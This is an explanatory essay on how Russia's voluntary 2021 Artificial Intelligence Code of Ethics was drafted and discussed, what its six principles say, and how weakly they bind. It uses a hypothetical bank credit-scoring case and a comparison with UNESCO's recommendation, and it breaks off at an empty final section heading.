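# The Drafting and Signing of Russia's AI Ethics Code, 2021

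## Why Russia wanted an AI ethics code

On 26 October 2021 a group of Russian companies, universities and state bodies signed the Artificial Intelligence Code of Ethics (the Code) at a forum in Moscow. It is a voluntary set of principles for those who build or use artificial intelligence (AI) for civilian purposes. The first signatories included Sberbank (Russia's largest bank), the internet company Yandex and the state nuclear corporation Rosatom. *First code of ethics of artificial intelligence signed in Russia*, a report that day by the state news agency TASS, attributes the Code to an industry association called the AI Alliance, the Analytical Center under the Russian Government, and the Ministry of Economic Development.

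### The bodies behind the Code

The AI Alliance, in full the Alliance in the Sphere of Artificial Intelligence, had six members in October 2021: Sberbank, by then called Sber; Yandex; the social media company VK; the telecoms operator MTS; the oil company Gazprom Neft; and the Russian Direct Investment Fund, a state fund. They announced the alliance in November 2019, a month after President Vladimir Putin approved the National Strategy for the Development of Artificial Intelligence to 2030 (the National Strategy).

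The National Strategy provided for such a body. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, published an English translation of the strategy as *On the Development of Artificial Intelligence in the Russian Federation* (2019). Paragraph 54 provides for an association to coordinate the businesses and scientific organisations that carry out the strategy, and paragraph 56 gives the association a part in drafting the Government's action plan. The AI Alliance took on this role. Interfax's *Putin orders that measures be drafted to support AI projects* summarises a later list of presidential instructions, in which Putin gave the Alliance tasks and deadlines by name, much as he would a ministry. The Alliance is not purely private either, since the state controls Sber, the investment fund and, through Gazprom, its subsidiary Gazprom Neft.

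Sber played the largest part in Russian AI policy. *Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in Russia* (Edmonds, Bendett and colleagues, 2021), a study from the American research organisation CNA, lists three national documents that the Government had Sber draft: a technology roadmap, the National Strategy itself, and the federal project that funds it. According to the study, Sber had also committed a great deal of its own money to the state's AI projects and stood to earn a great deal from AI. Sber was also a member of the association that wrote the ethics code.

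The Analytical Center, a state research institution that answers to the Government, advises but does not regulate. The Ministry of Economic Development has more direct powers. It decides, with other ministries, which firms may test new technology under relaxed rules. *Results of 2020* (2020), a review by the Moscow technology news site ICT.Moscow, describes the ministry as the agency responsible for coordinating work on the country's AI "ecosystem". Dmitry Chernyshenko, who became the Code's chief advocate in the Government, ranks above the ministry. He is the deputy prime minister who oversees the national programme "Digital Economy", which includes the federal AI project.

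### From the National Strategy to Putin's request

The National Strategy contains little about ethics. Paragraph 48 calls for "appropriate ethical standards" alongside changes to the law, then warns that excessive regulation could slow the technology down. Paragraph 49 lists seven lines of work on regulation. The first six concern access to data, simpler testing, exports, technical standards and investment, and the last is "formulating ethical rules for human interaction with artificial intelligence". The paragraph assigns no one to write these rules and sets no deadline for them beyond the general aim of having the necessary legal conditions in place by 2024.

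Paragraph 8 of the text hints at why the drafters wanted such rules. It notes that people find it very hard to interpret how neural networks reach their results, that users may therefore doubt or reject those results, and that low trust may hold back development. This worry is as much commercial as moral, and officials and companies repeated it in almost everything they later said about the Code.

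A month later, on 9 November 2019, Putin spoke at AI Journey, Sberbank's annual conference. He suggested that companies and "the professional community" think about drawing up a set of moral rules for dealings between people and AI, according to TASS's *Putin suggests drafting moral standards for human interaction with artificial intelligence*. The idea that the industry should write its own code is thus a year older than the speech that most accounts of the Code cite.

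In August 2020 the Government approved a Concept for regulating AI and robotics up to 2024, a plan for future law that contained no binding rules for developers. Edmonds and colleagues describe it as covering general goals, problems common to all industries (such as legal liability and exports), particular fields (such as medicine and transport), and financial support. According to ICT.Moscow's *Concept for the regulation of Artificial Intelligence and robotics until 2024* (2020), Prime Minister Mikhail Mishustin presented it as a way to remove barriers "from medicine to space", provided the technology stayed safe for people.

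Putin spoke at AI Journey again on 4 December 2020, this time by video link. CNA's newsletter *Artificial Intelligence in Russia* (2020) reprints much of the speech. He compared AI to the internet, which he said was a new sphere of activity but still subject to the old rules, both law and the "moral and ethical standards that humanity has elaborated over millennia". He said the same was true of AI, and that people had to keep control of the machines and think about the risks in advance. CNA's summary adds that he spoke of the importance of creating a moral-ethical code.

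Putin left the code to the industry. In the same speech, he gave the Government other tasks: bills on experimental legal regimes, a digital strategy for ten sectors of the economy and social sphere, a bill on developers' access to big data, due by early 2021, and better teaching of mathematics. TASS recalled in October 2021 that Putin had called for an "internal" code and had stressed the participation of professionals and business. Chernyshenko went further at the signing. According to HSE, a Moscow university, he said that Putin had entrusted the AI community with developing the code, and that the finished text fully met the President's request.

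A written list of presidential instructions followed the conference, and CNA (2021) reported on it briefly. It is doubtful that the list had much influence on the Code. TASS traced the Code to the speech. The business daily Kommersant (2021) traced it to the National Strategy and the federal AI project, and Chernyshenko also named the strategy in an interview with the paper. Neither TASS nor Kommersant mentioned an ethics item in the list or anyone to whom such an item was addressed.

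The budget of the federal project "Artificial Intelligence" gives some idea of how high a priority ethics was. The Government first approved the project in August 2020 and finalised it in early December, with a budget of 36.3 billion roubles for 2021–2024. According to CNA, 29.4 billion of this was to come from the federal budget. The largest sums went to pilot projects in industry (10.2 billion), research centres (7.3 billion) and grants to small businesses (7.08 billion). Public discussion of AI ethics was listed under remaining activities, with monitoring, an index of companies' readiness for AI and a national web portal. Together, these were allocated 900 million roubles, about 2.5% of the project's budget. A publicity campaign to raise confidence in AI had its own allocation of 300 million roubles and was meant to reach at least 32 million people.

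Accounts of the total differ. Sber had asked for 120 billion in its first draft, and Edmonds and colleagues report that Chernyshenko gave Putin a figure of 86.5 billion in December 2020, with 55 billion of it from Sber. Ethics was a minor expense on any of these figures. Officials may still have thought it important, since a code costs little to write. But all these plans present ethics as a way to help the industry grow, never as a reason to hold it back.

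### Why not a statute

Soft law means written rules that parties agree to follow but that no court or regulator enforces. Chernyshenko described the Code to Kommersant in similar terms, as "soft" regulation whose provisions are recommendations. He called self-regulation a more flexible alternative to stricter state control that allows quick decisions in fields such as driverless transport and medicine. He acknowledged that ethics could supplement law and technical standards but not replace them, and saw it as a way to lower the risk of mistakes where strict rules were not yet possible. The Government was not discussing making the Code compulsory, at least until it saw direct risks of breaches.

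In the same interview, Chernyshenko argued that developers must not make ethical mistakes at the design stage, because AI products scale up and any error reaches the users. If he is right, waiting for signs of trouble before writing binding rules means waiting until many people have been affected.

The companies had their own reasons to like a voluntary code. Vyacheslav Nikolaev, the head of MTS, said at the forum that business should limit itself without waiting for binding regulation. Alexander Krainov, who directs AI development at Yandex, said that users' trust is a company's most valuable capital, and that the Code was a way to increase it and let companies tell the public "we are good". Andzhey Arshavsky of Gazprom Neft called the signing a declaration and, in the good sense, an advertising campaign. He thought making it compulsory would destroy whatever was good in it.

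Some people wanted binding rules eventually. Ruslan Ibragimov, a vice-president of MTS, hoped that if enough companies joined, the Code's rules would become business custom, which Russian law recognises as a source of law. Olga Minaeva of ABBYY, a software company, wanted compulsory rules sooner in sensitive fields such as medicine. The state could, for instance, direct its own companies to work only with developers who had adopted the Code. A foreign guest, Kristian Bartholin of the Council of Europe's committee on AI, warned the forum that the social consequences could be very destructive without a system of liability. His committee was then doing preparatory work for binding rules. It had surveyed 260 experts from different countries, most of whom wanted stricter state regulation and thought that existing recommendations did not solve practical problems.

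Russian officials, by contrast, were moving towards fewer rules for new technology. Their main tool was the regulatory sandbox, which lets a firm test a product for a limited time under lighter rules than ordinary law imposes. A five-year sandbox for AI began in Moscow in July 2020. From January 2021, a federal law allowed sandboxes nationwide for AI and other digital technologies, initially for three years. Firms apply to the Ministry of Economic Development, which reviews their plans before the ministry for the relevant industry does. Edmonds and colleagues list robotic hotels, cargo drones and commercial self-driving cars among the first projects.

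Rustam Tikhonov, the official in charge of innovation at the Ministry of Economic Development, told Kommersant that a sandbox lets the state watch a technology at work and weigh its risks before setting permanent rules. Those rules can then differ from case to case, he said, because a driverless dump truck in a quarry is less dangerous than a pilotless airliner. A year earlier he had told ICT.Moscow that he wanted regulation that "minimally interferes with business" while protecting citizens' rights.

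A voluntary code fits this policy well. TASS noted that the code applies to ethical questions that Russian law does not yet regulate, and the state had just decided to leave many such questions open for some years. It is unclear whether unenforced promises are enough to deal with them. The Moscow law, for example, came with an amendment that let developers process people's anonymised health data without their consent, and Edmonds and colleagues report that numerous experts warned of abuse and of leaks that nobody could undo.

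### Company rules and public trust

Before the Code, according to Kommersant, only three Russian companies had rules of this kind: Sberbank, Yandex and ABBYY. Sber's appear to predate Putin's speech. A 2020 article in the Russian humanities journal *Гуманитарные ведомости* cites a Sber press release about internal ethical principles for AI projects, accessed on 3 December 2020, the day before he spoke. Alexander Vedyakhin, Sber's second-in-command, said that the bank's AI ethics committee was one of its most difficult, and that large corporations had lost clients and share value through ethical failures. A national code would spread to the rest of the market a practice that Sber, the Alliance's largest member, already had. Sber would also no longer be bound by principles that its competitors lacked, though nobody at the forum seems to have made this argument.

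The public argument for the code was about trust, a word the organisers put in the forum's title. The main evidence was a survey by the state pollster VTsIOM and National Priorities, a non-profit that publicises the Government's national projects. In the survey, 48% of Russians said they trusted AI and 42% said they did not. Kommersant compared the 48% with a world average of 28%. Chernyshenko called the Russian figure quite high and attributed it to benefits people could already see, the impartiality of machines, and a gradual rollout that had spared Russia the mishaps of Western countries.

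That reading is generous, since the population was split almost evenly. An earlier survey, cited by Edmonds and colleagues, suggests that attitudes worsened somewhat during the pandemic: 20% of Russians had a negative attitude to AI in July 2020, up from 12% in January. That survey and VTsIOM's asked different questions, so their results can't be read together as a trend, but the worries were similar. People in 2020 feared leaks, loss of privacy and technical failures, while those who distrusted AI in the VTsIOM survey mentioned errors, a lack of research on the technology, and not knowing how it worked.

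Nearly all respondents wanted humans to make the decisions. In medicine, 94% thought that AI should offer options and a human should decide, while 3% would let AI decide without a human. For education the figures were 92% and 5%. Even among the 48% who said they trusted AI, at least seven in eight must have wanted a human to make the final decision in medicine.

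## How the Code was drafted and discussed

There are few dated records of the Code's drafting. HSE University says the work took place in 2021, and the earliest firm date for a complete text is 16 September, less than six weeks before the signing.

### January to October 2021

In January, several politicians spoke about the ethics of AI in general terms, but none of them seems to have mentioned a draft of the Code. On 21 January, at a conference at Sberbank's corporate university, Anatoly Aksakov said that Russia needed to regulate the ethics of relations between humans and AI. Aksakov chaired the financial markets committee of the State Duma, the lower house of parliament. Gennady Zyuganov, the Communist leader, told the same audience that whoever invents an AI product has a moral responsibility for its use. Later that month Valentina Matvienko, speaker of the upper house, the Federation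 Council, said she would like to get involved in regulating the technology. CNA reported that she feared people would become "living robots", and that one might wake up to find that "instead of your husband there is a teakettle".

Oksana Tarasenko was the deputy minister of economic development in charge of the federal AI project, and her ministry later worked on the Code. In a February interview that CNA summarised, she said the state could not draw "red lines" around uses of AI that nobody had shown to be dangerous. She argued that research should come first, and that only a confirmed risk would justify a ban or a limit.

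On 1 March Sber published ethical principles covering control, explainability, reliability, responsible use and fairness. These may be a finished version of the internal principles it had announced before Putin's speech. Much of their content reappears in the Code, as expected given Sber's weight in the AI Alliance, but there is no evidence that the drafters started from Sber's text. Sber's principles concern its own systems, customers and employees, and include nothing like the Code's principle that developing AI matters more than competition.

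The record then has a gap of several months. CNA published no issues of its nominally biweekly newsletter on Russian AI between 12 March (issue 22) and 8 October (issue 23). The first draft was probably written during this period, but neither the Alliance nor the Government appears to have said when it was ready or who had seen it.

In July Prime Minister Mishustin signed a decree creating an AI centre inside the Analytical Center to monitor the federal project and help run competitions for subsidies and develop norms. According to the October 2021 issue of CNA's *AI and Autonomy in Russia*, one of the centre's first projects was a round table on the ethics code at the Federation Council. The Alliance reported on this meeting on 16 September and said it had already developed a code, which was under discussion.

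CNA's October issue gave 12 October, less than four weeks after the round table, as the date for releasing the Code at a public event. The release came two weeks later, on 26 October, and nobody seems to have explained the delay.

### Who wrote it

AI Alliance Russia described its partners' role inconsistently. In *AI Ethics Code discussed at the Federation Council* (2021), it wrote that it had developed the Code "with the support" of the Analytical Center and the Ministry of Economic Development. In *AI Ethics Code discussed at the Civic Chamber*, it wrote that its members had developed the Code "together with" the same two bodies. On the day of the signing, it went back to "support" and added the Presidential Administration to the supporters. Since the Alliance used both phrases, it would be unwise to read much into either.

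Still, the accounts imply different roles for the state. TASS reports that the Alliance wrote the Code "jointly with" the Analytical Center and the ministry. If that is literally true, the ministry that decides which firms may test AI under relaxed rules also helped write those firms' ethical rules, and "self-regulation" overstates the firms' independence. If the state only gave support, the companies wrote their own rules, much as Putin had asked.

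The October issue of CNA's *AI and Autonomy in Russia* (2021) gives the state the largest role. It says the Code was being developed in the Analytical Center's AI centre, in collaboration with the ministry, and does not mention the Alliance. But CNA was drawing on press releases from the Analytical Center, which had every reason to put itself first. The November issue names all three bodies as "jointly preparing" the draft. Kommersant credits the Alliance and the Analytical Center and leaves out the ministry.

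The Presidential Administration's role is the hardest to assess. Only the Alliance mentions it, and "support" could mean anything from a letter of support to detailed editing. Any real involvement would matter because the President had asked the industry to write the Code, and his own staff would have been helping it fulfil that request.

According to HSE, work on the Code took place at the Alliance, together with the two state bodies and with the "active participation" of HSE's experts. HSE's account names only one of these experts, Ruslan Ibragimov, the university's director of legal research. He was also a vice-president of MTS, an Alliance member, so his involvement is weak evidence that independent academics contributed. Ibragimov expected the Code's provisions to be incorporated into technical standards and law.

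Later accounts give most of the credit to the companies. AI Alliance Russia's slide presentation *AI Ethics Code* names the Alliance as the developer, alongside "the scientific community and public institutions", and again describes the state as giving support. DataGuidance's *Russia* (2024) reports that a government body, the National Center for Artificial Intelligence Development, also credited the Code to the Alliance and academics, with support from the ministry.

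The people who spoke about the drafting also point to the companies. Andrey Neznamov, who presented the draft's principles in public, ran Sber's centre for AI regulation and headed the Alliance's working group on regulation. Alexander Vedyakhin said at the signing that Sberbank had "considerably contributed" to the Code. Vyacheslav Nikolaev said MTS was happy to share its expertise, and Anatoly Braverman of the Russian Direct Investment Fund spoke of "joint drafting" by the market's players. None of them named an official who wrote any of the text. Most likely, the companies, led by Sber, did most of the writing, while state bodies arranged the discussions and the launch. Neznamov's working group seems the most likely drafter, though the Alliance does not say so outright.

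### Three places of discussion

On the day of the signing, the Alliance said the draft had gone through "expert and public discussions" at the Federation Council, the Civic Chamber and the non-profit organisation Digital Economy.

The main speaker in the Alliance's report was Senator Irina Rukavishnikova, first deputy chair of the Federation Council's committee on constitutional legislation. She welcomed the round table as "one of the first public discussions" of the text, so there may have been earlier ones. She said that a code was not enough, that parliament had to take a direct part in defining AI in law, and that the code's principles should develop into legal norms and enforcement practice.

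Neznamov was more cautious. He said that common approaches to regulating AI, and their "harmonious introduction into the legal field", were becoming more important, and that ethical recommendations could help the technology a great deal. The Alliance's report describes the future Code as a recommendation, and says adherents would confirm their compliance voluntarily. Rukavishnikova disagreed about what should come after a voluntary code, but she did not object to the code itself in the remarks that the Alliance printed.

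Other senators shared her view. Realnoe Vremya's *Federation Council's Board decides in Innopolis how to provide digital breakthrough* describes a meeting of the Council's digital economy board late in 2021, where Chernyshenko also spoke. The board proposed developing an AI ethics code and writing it into law, along with a mechanism to compensate people for damage that AI causes. Andrey Turchak, first deputy speaker of the Council, wanted a legal ban on building discriminatory parameters into AI. He also wanted disclosure of the criteria that AI uses in decisions about citizens. The meeting probably took place after the signing. If so, Russia already had a code, and the senators were asking for a binding one.

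The Civic Chamber is a consultative body meant to give civil society a voice in government. The Alliance wrote that the hearing took place "today", but its account is undated. The account refers to a draft, which puts the hearing before 26 October. September or October seems most likely, because Rukavishnikova called the round table one of the first discussions.

Alexander Krainov of Yandex argued there that AI systems carry out tasks affecting millions of people, so the scale of any error grows dramatically. "We need restraining mechanisms," he said. His wording was stronger than Tarasenko's warning against red lines, and it came from a developer rather than a regulator. But the mechanism under discussion was a voluntary code that his own company had helped to produce, and the Alliance does not report him asking for anything stricter.

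Neznamov then set out the draft's main principles. The first priority in developing AI was to protect the interests of every person, and humans were responsible for the consequences of using it. AI could and should be introduced immediately wherever it would benefit people. Information about the technology had to be as open and truthful as possible, including about its failures.

The Alliance says that officials, researchers, public figures and IT companies attended the discussion at the Civic Chamber. It quotes only Krainov and Neznamov, both from companies that belonged to the Alliance. It recorded no criticism of the draft or requests for changes there.

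Almost nothing is known about how the draft was discussed at Digital Economy, one of the three places of discussion. The Alliance gives no date, speakers or requests. Digital Economy's AI working group would have been a natural setting. Alexei Sidoryuk took over the organisation's AI work from Sergei Nakvasin in February 2021, and by October TASS was quoting Nakvasin as deputy head of the Analytical Center, which had helped to prepare the draft. This connection makes the consultation look less like an outside check, though it is hardly sinister in a field this small.

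### Five hundred experts or a thousand

According to HSE, Chernyshenko said at the forum that about 500 experts had helped develop the Code. In its slides, the Alliance says it "discussed" the Code with more than 1,000 people.

These figures probably count different things. Taking part in development suggests some contribution to the text, while a discussion could include everyone who attended. The slides describe the 1,000 as working for the Federation Council, the Civic Chamber, Digital Economy and the Analytical Center. The draft was discussed at three of those four, so the figure may be a mistranslation of total attendance. The slides also date from after the forum, since they mention UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics as already adopted, which happened in November 2021. Some of the 1,000 may therefore have discussed the Code after the companies had signed it.

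On this reading both numbers could be right, but neither is easy to check because there is no known list of the experts. Even 500 people are too many to have drafted a 12-page document in the ordinary sense, so most of them must have commented on it or listened to others comment.

### How public the discussion was

In September the Alliance spoke of a "broad expert and public discussion", but its list of participants (developers, business and state authorities) did not include the wider public.

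No public draft of the Code, open call for comments or published set of responses has been found. Other Russian bodies published drafts on related subjects that year. In January, the communications regulator Roskomnadzor issued a draft order on how people consent to the processing of their personal data, with discussion scheduled to run until 10 February. The Big Data Association, an industry group, responded by asking for more detail. In October, shortly before the signing, the national committee on technical standards for AI published 36 draft standards.

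The recorded consultation consisted of meetings at institutions, and people could respond only to a text that the Alliance had already written. A voluntary code may not need the same procedure as an official order, and a private citizen could perhaps have written to the Alliance anyway. But the Code's declared purpose was to win the trust of the people on whom companies would use AI, and this consultation was a poor way to find out what worried them, though it was a reasonable way to find out whether companies and officials would accept the document.

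### What the discussion changed

Krainov said the drafters had added a point protecting each individual. This fits his argument at the forum, reported by Kommersant, that the law of large numbers cannot apply to AI and that developers must treat every error as a serious problem because it may lead to discrimination. If he meant the words about "every person" in the first principle, the drafters must have added them before the Civic Chamber hearing, because they were already in the draft that Neznamov summarised there.

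A graphic in Kommersant may reflect other changes. It lists eight principles, while the article beside it covers the six in the signed Code. Some of the graphic's wording is closer to Neznamov's summary than to the final text.

| Subject | Neznamov at the Civic Chamber | Kommersant's graphic | The six signed principles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where to use AI | It can and should be introduced immediately where it benefits people | It can and should be introduced where it benefits people | Use it for its intended purpose and introduce it where it benefits people |
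| What to be open about | Level of development, risks, successes and failures | Level of development, capabilities, risks, successes and failures | Level of development, capabilities and risks |
| National borders | Not in the summary | AI and its ethics lie beyond borders | No such principle |
| Revision | Not in the summary | Ethical principles develop with new knowledge, challenges and opportunities | No such principle |

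The simplest explanation is that Kommersant's designers worked from a draft, or from a presentation based on one, because the shared phrase about successes and failures is unlikely to be a coincidence. Without a draft containing all eight principles, this remains a guess, and the newspaper may have used some other summary.

If the guess is right, the drafters made the principle on introducing AI slightly more careful, removed the word "failures" from the one on openness, and dropped two others, though some form of the idea of revision remained. Tatyana Matveeva, who headed the President's directorate for information technology, said at the forum that the Code should stay open to revision as the technology developed.

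## What the Code says and how far it binds

The first part of the Code sets out six principles, each divided into numbered clauses. The second part covers whom the Code addresses and how organisations join. The AI Alliance published an English version, *Artificial Intelligence Code of Ethics* (2021), but it does not reliably show how strong each clause is. The Russian text has three main strengths of wording: *dolzhny* (must), *sleduyet* (should) and *rekomenduyetsya* (is encouraged to). The English version usually softens "must" to "should". Occasionally it makes a clause stronger, as when it says that developers "should" monitor risks over the long term, where the Russian only encourages them to.

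Even "must" is weaker than it looks, since every clause is only a recommendation. It marks the firmest promises, but nobody can enforce them.

### Whom and what the Code covers

The Code is meant for AI systems used only for civilian purposes. A company that sells the same navigation software to farms and to the army could argue that the Code doesn't cover that software. Police work is not military, so the Code seems to cover facial recognition by the police.

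The Code also applies only to matters that Russian legislation and technical regulations do not yet cover, so its scope shrinks whenever parliament passes a law on AI. Another English edition from AI Alliance Russia refers to "national legislation and international rules" instead of Russian law, presumably to suit foreign signatories. Despite this limit, some clauses repeat existing legal duties. Clause 1.3, for example, requires developers to know and obey Russian law.

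The Code addresses people and organisations it calls "AI Actors", a term it defines very broadly. The term covers anyone, including foreigners, involved in the life cycle of an AI system that is in Russia or affects people there. The list names developers, customers, data suppliers, testers, manufacturers and operators, as well as those who write regulations and standards. It ends with anyone whose actions could affect a system's results or who makes decisions with its help. A loan officer who reads a computer's score and a ministry official drafting a rule about such scores are both AI Actors.

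The Code sets out what all AI Actors must do, but only those who join have promised to do it, and very few have joined.

### The six principles

The first principle is to give priority to protecting people's interests and rights, both collective and individual. Under its opening clause, developers should consider people's creative potential and cognitive abilities, "moral, spiritual and cultural values", and the traditions of peoples.

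Clause 1.4 says that AI Actors must take steps to make sure that their algorithms and data do not lead to intentional discrimination. This duty makes more sense for a model bought from someone else than for an organisation's own, since an organisation would already know if it were discriminating on purpose. According to Kommersant, Alexander Krainov of Yandex told the forum that discrimination often comes from patterns in the training data that the developer cannot see, rather than from the developer's prejudice. Speakers there also recalled Amazon's failed recruitment software, which favoured men. If Amazon did not intend that result, the requirement in 1.4 would not have covered it. The Code only encourages AI Actors to use tools that would detect such bias.

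Under an exception in the clause, rules that make a system work differently for different groups of users cannot count as discrimination if the AI Actor openly declares them. The drafters may have had student discounts or age limits in mind, but the exception applies to groups defined by any characteristic the clause lists, including race, nationality, religion and political views. Read literally, it excuses any unequal treatment that a company announces. This is a strange exception for a code of ethics, though it cannot permit what a statute forbids.

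The second principle is about acting responsibly when creating and using AI. It has firm clauses on harm, personal data and security. Clause 2.5 is softer. It encourages AI Actors to tell users in good faith that they are dealing with AI, when human rights or critical areas of a person's life are at stake, and to let the user end the interaction.

Clause 2.9 is headed "Control of the recursive self-improvement of AISs", meaning AI systems that repeatedly improve themselves, but the text below the heading does not discuss self-improvement. It encourages AI Actors to cooperate in checking information about ways to create universal or "strong" AI, as opposed to systems built for particular tasks, and in preventing the threats it could pose. It also states that the use of "strong" AI must be under state control. This sentence does not cover development, and an industry code cannot oblige the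 state to control anything. At the forum, Anna Serebryanikova of the Big Data Association expected "strong" AI in seven to ten years, while Igor Pivovarov of the Moscow Institute of Physics and Technology thought it would take several decades. Alexander Osadchuk of the Defence Ministry wanted "guaranteed control" over its development, though the Code does not apply to the ministry's weapons.

Under the third principle, a human is always responsible for what an AI system does. Under clause 3.1, AI Actors should keep every system under comprehensive human oversight, to an extent that depends on its purpose. They should also make its use transparent and allow a person to cancel or prevent socially or legally significant decisions "where reasonably applicable". In the Russian text, that phrase qualifies only the provisions on transparency and on cancelling or preventing decisions, not the one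 on oversight.

Clause 3.2 is firmer. It bars AI Actors from handing over moral choices to a system or delegating responsibility for the consequences of its decisions. The "human" who answers for those consequences may be a company, since the clause includes legal entities. With modern systems, one firm often builds a model, another adapts it and a third acts on the results. The clause does not settle which of them is responsible for what, and the Code only encourages them to work it out.

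The fourth principle is to use AI for its intended purpose and introduce it where it brings benefit. Under clause 4.2, AI Actors "must" encourage the development of safe and ethical AI, with national priorities in mind, whereas the Code only encourages risk assessment.

The fifth principle places the development of AI above the interests of competition. Its clauses are milder than this heading. They encourage AI Actors to compare systems honestly, warn each other of critical vulnerabilities, make data more available and help build national software libraries. None mentions prices or markets, though the heading could sound like an excuse for a cartel, coming from an association of some of Russia's largest companies. The sixth principle calls for "maximum" transparency about AI's capabilities and risks, but both of its clauses are also only encouragement.

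### A bank's credit-scoring model

Suppose that a bank has joined the Code and uses a model, trained on its past loans, to estimate how likely each applicant is to default. It automatically refuses anyone whose estimated risk is too high. These are its commitments under the five most relevant clauses:

| Clause | Must or should | Is encouraged to |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 Discrimination | Must check that data and algorithms do not lead to intentional discrimination | Use tools that detect and prevent discrimination |
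| 1.5 Risk | None | Assess the effects on people and their rights, and monitor the risks over time |
| 2.5 Disclosure | None | Tell applicants that they are dealing with AI, and let them stop |
| 3.1 Oversight | Should oversee the model and, where reasonably applicable, let a person reverse its decisions | None |
| 3.2 Responsibility | Must not leave moral choices or responsibility to the model | Define who is responsible at each stage |

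The bank refuses a loan to a woman who could easily have repaid it. Its model links phone numbers like hers to higher default rates, and those numbers are common among people of one nationality. Krainov warned of this kind of accident. Nobody at the bank intended it, so the bank has probably kept its promise under 1.4. A test for bias might have caught the problem, but the bank had made no firm commitment to run one. The Code contains no such tests, although Alexander Tormasov, rector of Innopolis University, proposed at the forum that every claim that a technology is ethical should come with a set of them. One example was a loan algorithm that ignores sex and nationality.

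Clause 1.5 could have helped earlier, because it encourages risk assessment even while a developer is assembling the data. It also encourages assessment by a neutral third party for "critical applications" in "special cases", if this does not endanger trade secrets. The Code does not define either term, so the bank can decide for itself that neither applies to lending to individuals.

Clause 2.5 would probably apply to a loan applicant who talked to a bank's chatbot. If a model scored her application out of sight, the bank could say that she never interacted with it. Even if the clause applies, it only lets her end the interaction. It doesn't entitle her to have a person decide, so she may end up without a loan.

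The loan applicant's best hope is clause 3.1. A refusal of credit is arguably a socially significant decision, so someone at the bank should be able to reverse it. But a bank that handles thousands of small loans a day might argue that reviewing each refusal is not "reasonably applicable". Under clause 3.2, the bank, as a legal entity, is at least responsible for the refusal and cannot blame the computer. The Code gives her no right to an explanation, a complaint procedure or compensation, so she would have to rely on the law for those.

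### How organisations join, and what follows

The Code sets up a Commission that considers organisations' applications to join and keeps a public register of signatories. The AI Alliance runs the Commission's secretariat. The Code allows for working groups drawn from business, science and government, but it sets no rules for who sits on the Commission and no grounds for refusing an applicant.

Each signatory appoints an ethics officer, who is responsible for carrying out the Code and acts as the organisation's contact on ethical questions. The Code encourages signatories to do this within two months, though Kommersant reported the deadline as mandatory. Under the Russian text, a signatory may also set up an internal ethics commission. The English version is again misleading, since it has the officers creating these commissions.

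The Alliance later posted on its site a draft model regulation (2023) that sets out the officer's tasks, rights and duties and makes the officer an employee of the signatory. According to *From Principles to Practice*, an article on the Code's spread abroad, signatories' officers may be nominated to the Commission. This arrangement is sensible for sharing experience but provides only weak supervision.

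The Code provides for no fines or other sanctions, and it has no procedure for investigating a breach or removing a signatory from the register. The nearest thing to a penalty is a clause that allows AI Actors to compile a public collection of best "and/or worst" practices, which need not identify the companies concerned.

Joining and following the Code, however, "may be taken into account" in granting support to an AI Actor or in other dealings with it. The Code does not require officials to apply this clause when they award subsidies, but if they did, a small company that depended on subsidies might find the Code much less voluntary than Sber would. Kommersant reported that experts thought such incentives premature.

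Chernyshenko told Kommersant that the Government would recommend that federal and regional authorities, research organisations and state companies bring all their AI projects into line with the ethical principles. An annual forum would review progress. On the day of the signing, TASS's *AI Code of Ethics will help eliminate risks* reported that the Code would also become part of the federal AI project and of Russia's strategy for the information society. State companies would find it hard to ignore a recommendation from a deputy prime minister, so the Code may affect the state sector more than its wording suggests.

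### The dispute over its force

The following August, in TASS's *Code of AI ethics does not contain exact technology definitions*, Ludmila Bogatyreva of the agency Polylog called many of the Code's provisions ambiguous and asked what the criteria were for "reasonably applicable" human supervision. She wanted clearer rules and a sound regulatory foundation. She slightly misread clause 3.1, where the phrase limits the power to overrule a machine, not supervision in general. Her objection still stands, because that power matters more to the person affected.

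Some of the Code's supporters saw the same difficulty. Sergei Izrailit of the Skolkovo innovation foundation, a signatory, told the forum that interpreting the Code took a lot of common sense and that its provisions needed to be more concrete.

This is a problem for Ruslan Ibragimov's hope that the Code would become business custom. Under Russia's Civil Code, a custom is a rule of conduct that people in some field have established and widely apply, so signatures alone cannot create one. Companies would have to behave consistently, and a court would have to be able to identify the rule they were following. "Tell customers when they are talking to a machine" is specific enough that it could become a custom, but "Take a responsible approach" is too vague.

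Andzhey Arshavsky, who opposed compulsion, wanted the Code to be tried in practice for a while. His argument is reasonable for companies that already care about their reputations but weaker for those that don't. Yakov Somov, director of the education company Lektorium, told the same forum that a start-up should "ignore ethics" and look for profit, leaving ethical questions to the state and the corporations that buy its products. Arshavsky replied that the buyer must be sure that a product will do no harm.

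Olga Minaeva proposed binding requirements in fields such as medicine, with state companies dealing only with developers who follow the Code. This would not require changing the Code's text. Arshavsky would presumably object to the state ordering it, but a large buyer that insists on ethical suppliers has much the same effect on a start-up.

Chernyshenko ruled out compulsion unless the Government saw direct risks of breaches. But signatories have no duty to report ethical failures to the Commission or to the state, so the Government would have to rely on journalists, courts and complaints from the public to learn of them. The Code encourages developers to warn each other of critical vulnerabilities and requires ways of telling users and developers about outside interference with a system, but neither provision covers a biased credit model.

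### The comparison with UNESCO

Andrey Neznamov of Sber told Kommersant that the Code already took account of all the main principles in UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics, so Russia needed no further documents. He added that the Code had a wider range of mechanisms for putting those principles into practice.

His first claim is largely accurate for the general principles, which Kommersant lists as human rights, avoiding harm, non-discrimination, safety, privacy and data protection, and human responsibility. Each has a counterpart in the Code, though some are weaker there.

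UNESCO holds that nobody should use AI for mass surveillance or for social scoring, in which an authority rates people on their behaviour. The Code mentions neither, and its general clauses would not clearly rule them out. The ban on harm in 2.4 covers life, health, property and the environment, but not privacy or liberty. The data clause requires compliance with the law, so it would not prevent surveillance that the law permits. A social-scoring scheme that openly declared its rules for different groups could even fall under the exception in 1.4.

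Neznamov could reply that he spoke only of principles and that these are applications of them. A critic of mass surveillance could also quote the Code's clauses on human rights and free will. But a plain prohibition is much harder to argue around, and Russia's Code has none on these subjects, though they were well known. In the Council of Europe's survey, experts put scoring for access to public services and facial recognition among the most dangerous uses of AI, and half opposed facial recognition in public places.

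The claim about mechanisms is partly right. The Code has ethics officers, a Commission and a register, but it does not call for signatories to report on their progress. UNESCO, by Neznamov's own account, expects countries to report on theirs and plans a method for judging how well they have done.

### Sector codes and the law of 2026

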